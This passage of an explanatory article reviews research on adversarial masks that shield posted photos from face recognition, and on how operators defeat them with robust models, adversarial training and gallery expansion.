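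The test contained equal numbers of masked and clean photos, which makes the second figure look better than it would if masked photos were rarer. The two rates imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 0.2% of clean photos. If only one photo in 1,000 were masked, about two thirds of the flagged photos would be clean. These false flags would hardly matter to an operator who only wants to discard masked photos, but they would matter to anyone the police investigated for using a mask. Discarding masked photos works only if some clean ones exist, though a single clean photo in the gallery was enough to greatly reduce the protection.

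Making a model resist masks can reduce its accuracy. The adapted CLIP model recognized 92% of clean photos, compared with 96.6% for MagFace. To avoid most of this loss, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran MagFace first and used the more resistant model only when MagFace found no close match. They set the cut-off for a close match so that fewer than 2% of clean photos needed the second model. The combined system was at least as accurate as MagFace alone and kept most of the resistance.

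This would be harder in a very large gallery, because the second model runs only if the first finds no close match, and among millions of strangers the first will often find one. An operator with a human reviewer could instead show the reviewer the best match from each model. In the test, this pair included the right person more often than MagFace's top two matches, which did so 96.8% of the time.

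### A classifier in place of matching

An appendix to the retest is relevant to the claim that open-set systems are harder to attack. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues kept the feature extractor and the Fawkes 1.0 and LowKey masks, but replaced nearest-neighbour matching with a classifier trained on all 530 celebrities. This is close to the controlled comparison missing from the experiments on masked probes, although here the masks are on the photos that the system learns from.

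The masks caused errors 73% to 77% of the time with nearest-neighbour matching, and at least 93% of the time with the closed-set version, which used a trained linear layer on the same frozen extractor. They were less effective when training could also change the extractor than when it changed only the linear layer.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues attribute the gap to the linear layer's limited capacity, but the decision rule probably matters too. Nearest-neighbour matching succeeds if one masked photo stays close enough to the probe, while a linear layer must represent all the person's photos with one weight vector. That advantage comes from having many gallery photos, so it is weak evidence about masked probes, where a single mask has to fool either system.

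Training on the masks removed the gap. All three versions then recognized masked users about as well as other people.

### Posted photos as probes

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues limit their argument to masks on gallery photos. They write that masks on probes favour the user, because the operator has to choose a model first and the user can adapt to it. This is true of a pattern that someone wears past a camera, because they can switch to a different one if it stops working.

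A posted photo is different, even when it serves as a probe, because a service that can't identify it today can store it and search again with every new model. The model then comes after the mask, as with gallery photos. The advantage depends on whether the operator can keep the photo, not on whether it is a probe or a gallery photo.

Searching with several models also makes it more likely that at least one will identify the person in a masked photo. If the photo has a 90% chance of resisting each of five models, and the results are independent, the chance that it resists all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Real models share many weaknesses, so the true figure would probably be higher. But the operator has to work out which of five different answers is right, and each extra search can produce another false match.

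*SoK* (Wenger, Shan and colleagues, 2021), a survey of tools against face recognition, reports that some operators add probe photos to the reference database after identifying them. The US border agency does this with photos of foreign travellers.

In *DivTrackee versus DynTracker*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested a search that starts with one photo of the person and adds every posted photo it recognizes to the gallery. Once the search recognizes one masked photo, that photo can help it recognize others with similar masks. OPOM has the same weakness when masked photos enter the gallery. Against this search, the makeup method CLIP2Protect protected fewer than 20% of photos.

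Fan and colleagues' method, DivTrackee, varies a person's masks by picking a different guide image at random for each photo and penalizing similarity to photos it has already masked. They report that this raised protection by more than 40%. The variety should help against a growing gallery, but the operator can still search the same photos again with a better model.

### Training against generated edits

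*StyleAT*, from September 2026, includes a test that resembles the stored-photo case. Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *StyleAT*, trained face networks to resist edits from image generators, such as slight changes in age, pose or lighting. They needed a fast attack to produce the training examples, so they built one called BoundStyle. It finds the code l from which the image generator StyleGAN3 (G) can redraw the photo, and then changes the code:

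minimize cos(f(G(l + δ)), f(r)) subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ β

Here, r is another photo of the same person, and a larger β allows larger edits. BoundStyle takes about 8 seconds per photo, compared with 79 for DiffPrivate, an attack based on a diffusion model. During training, StyleAT uses a weaker version of BoundStyle with 3 steps instead of 30.

The training combines three triplet losses. For their ResNet, the total was

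L = 0.35·L_clean + 0.45·L_edited + 0.20·L_noise

The first loss uses clean photos, the second uses photos edited by BoundStyle, and the third adds pixel noise of up to 24 to the edited photos. The stranger in each triplet is the most similar one in the batch.

The next table shows how often the ResNet still matched edited LFW photos to the right person at a false acceptance rate of 0.01. The attacker had full access to each network. The last column comes from a separate study, in which 181 people judged whether pairs of photos from LFW and VGG-Face showed the same person.

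| Edit | Ordinary ResNet | ResNet with StyleAT | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 99.5% | about 85% |
| BoundStyle, β = 1 | 93.5% | 97.7% | 64.8% |
| BoundStyle, β = 2 | 70.8% | 84.3% | 48.2% |
| BoundStyle, β = 3 | 39.5% | 50.7% | 33.2% |
| DiffPrivate, size 4 | 71.8% | 86.6% | 54.9% |
| DiffPrivate, size 6 | 33.8% | 47.2% | 47.0% |

StyleAT helped against DiffPrivate even though its training never used DiffPrivate. The gains were smaller on the VGG-Face photos, where recognition under the strongest BoundStyle edits rose only from 34.6% to 35.3%. Edits strong enough to fool the ordinary network usually also made the person hard for strangers to recognize. The people in the study didn't know the faces personally, and a user's friends would probably do better.

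For a posted photo, the more relevant test is the one in which Shapira and colleagues ran the hardened network on photos the attacker had edited using the ordinary one. With the strongest DiffPrivate edits, a second network called RepVGG recognized 38.0% of the LFW photos before StyleAT and 88.9% after it. Adversarial training can therefore undo most of the protection on existing photos. These edits were made with a surrogate identical to the original target model, an advantage a real user wouldn't have. The results also cover only generated edits, so they don't show how well StyleAT resists the noise masks in OPOM or LowKey.

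Shapira and colleagues also measured how well the two attacks transfer among seven undefended networks, including a transformer. Their score is

T = average of (success rate on the target ÷ success rate on the surrogate)

A score of 1 means nothing is lost in transfer. BoundStyle scored 0.76 on LFW and 0.86 on VGG-Face, while DiffPrivate scored 0.43 and 0.68. Both change broad features, but DiffPrivate also adds fine noise, so the difference fits the earlier evidence that smoother changes transfer better.

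To test whether DiffPrivate transferred poorly because it overfitted to the surrogate, Shapira and colleagues ran it for different numbers of steps. The score was 0.53 after 20 steps and 0.61 after 70, with small fluctuations in between, so more steps did not reduce transfer. These runs continued after the photo had fooled the surrogate, while the main test stopped at that point and scored only 0.43. Stopping early may therefore explain part of the gap between DiffPrivate and BoundStyle, though 0.61 is still below BoundStyle's 0.76.

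StyleAT did not clearly reduce accuracy on clean photos. The largest drop, for RepVGG on VGG-Face, was from 100% to 99.4%, which is one pair out of 156. The LFW test had only 216 pairs. Tests this small could easily miss a loss of one percentage point, which would matter to a service that runs millions of searches. A company could easily afford the training, which took four days on eight graphics processors for each network, after about nine processor-days of preparation.

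### Replies from the designers of masks

Before the retest, Shan and colleagues had acknowledged that Fawkes was not future-proof and that a later workaround could expose photos it had protected. In one of their tests, protection fell to 64% when the operator's model had much more adversarial training than the user's surrogate. A more visible mask restored it to 100%, but a user would have to choose that mask before posting. Cherepanova and colleagues likewise warned that specially built systems might get around LowKey.

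When Fawkes launched, co-author Ben Zhao nevertheless expected such tools to have a significant long-term role, despite short-term countermeasures, according to the University of Chicago's computer science department. A year later, the department described a "cat-and-mouse arms race" between the Fawkes developers and Microsoft's service. Updated masks can protect new photos, but not those that an operator has already copied.

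Wenger and colleagues defend a narrower aim, which is protection against an operator who works at scale and isn't looking for anyone in particular. They accept that current tools would probably fail against a targeted effort. Some adaptive attacks are less of a concern under this assumption, since an operator may not bother to train against a tool that few people use. Masks are still exposed to the simpler strategy of waiting for better models, because an operator who installs one for ordinary reasons will also recognize more of the masked photos.

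The two sides also disagree about legislation. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need it instead of masks. According to UChicago CS, Emily Wenger, a co-author of Fawkes, told an interviewer that companies would exploit loopholes in the law and that tools like Fawkes fill the gap. That is a reason to want a working tool, but it isn't evidence that masks will keep working.

If each user's masks depended on a secret random choice, training a model to resist them could be harder, because a model trained on one person's masks might not resist another's. Fawkes 1.0 added a random choice of surrogate, according to Softpedia's *What's new in Fawkes 1.0* (2023), but the retrained extractor resisted its masks anyway. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call designing such a mask an open problem and point out that even a successful one could fail against a later model.
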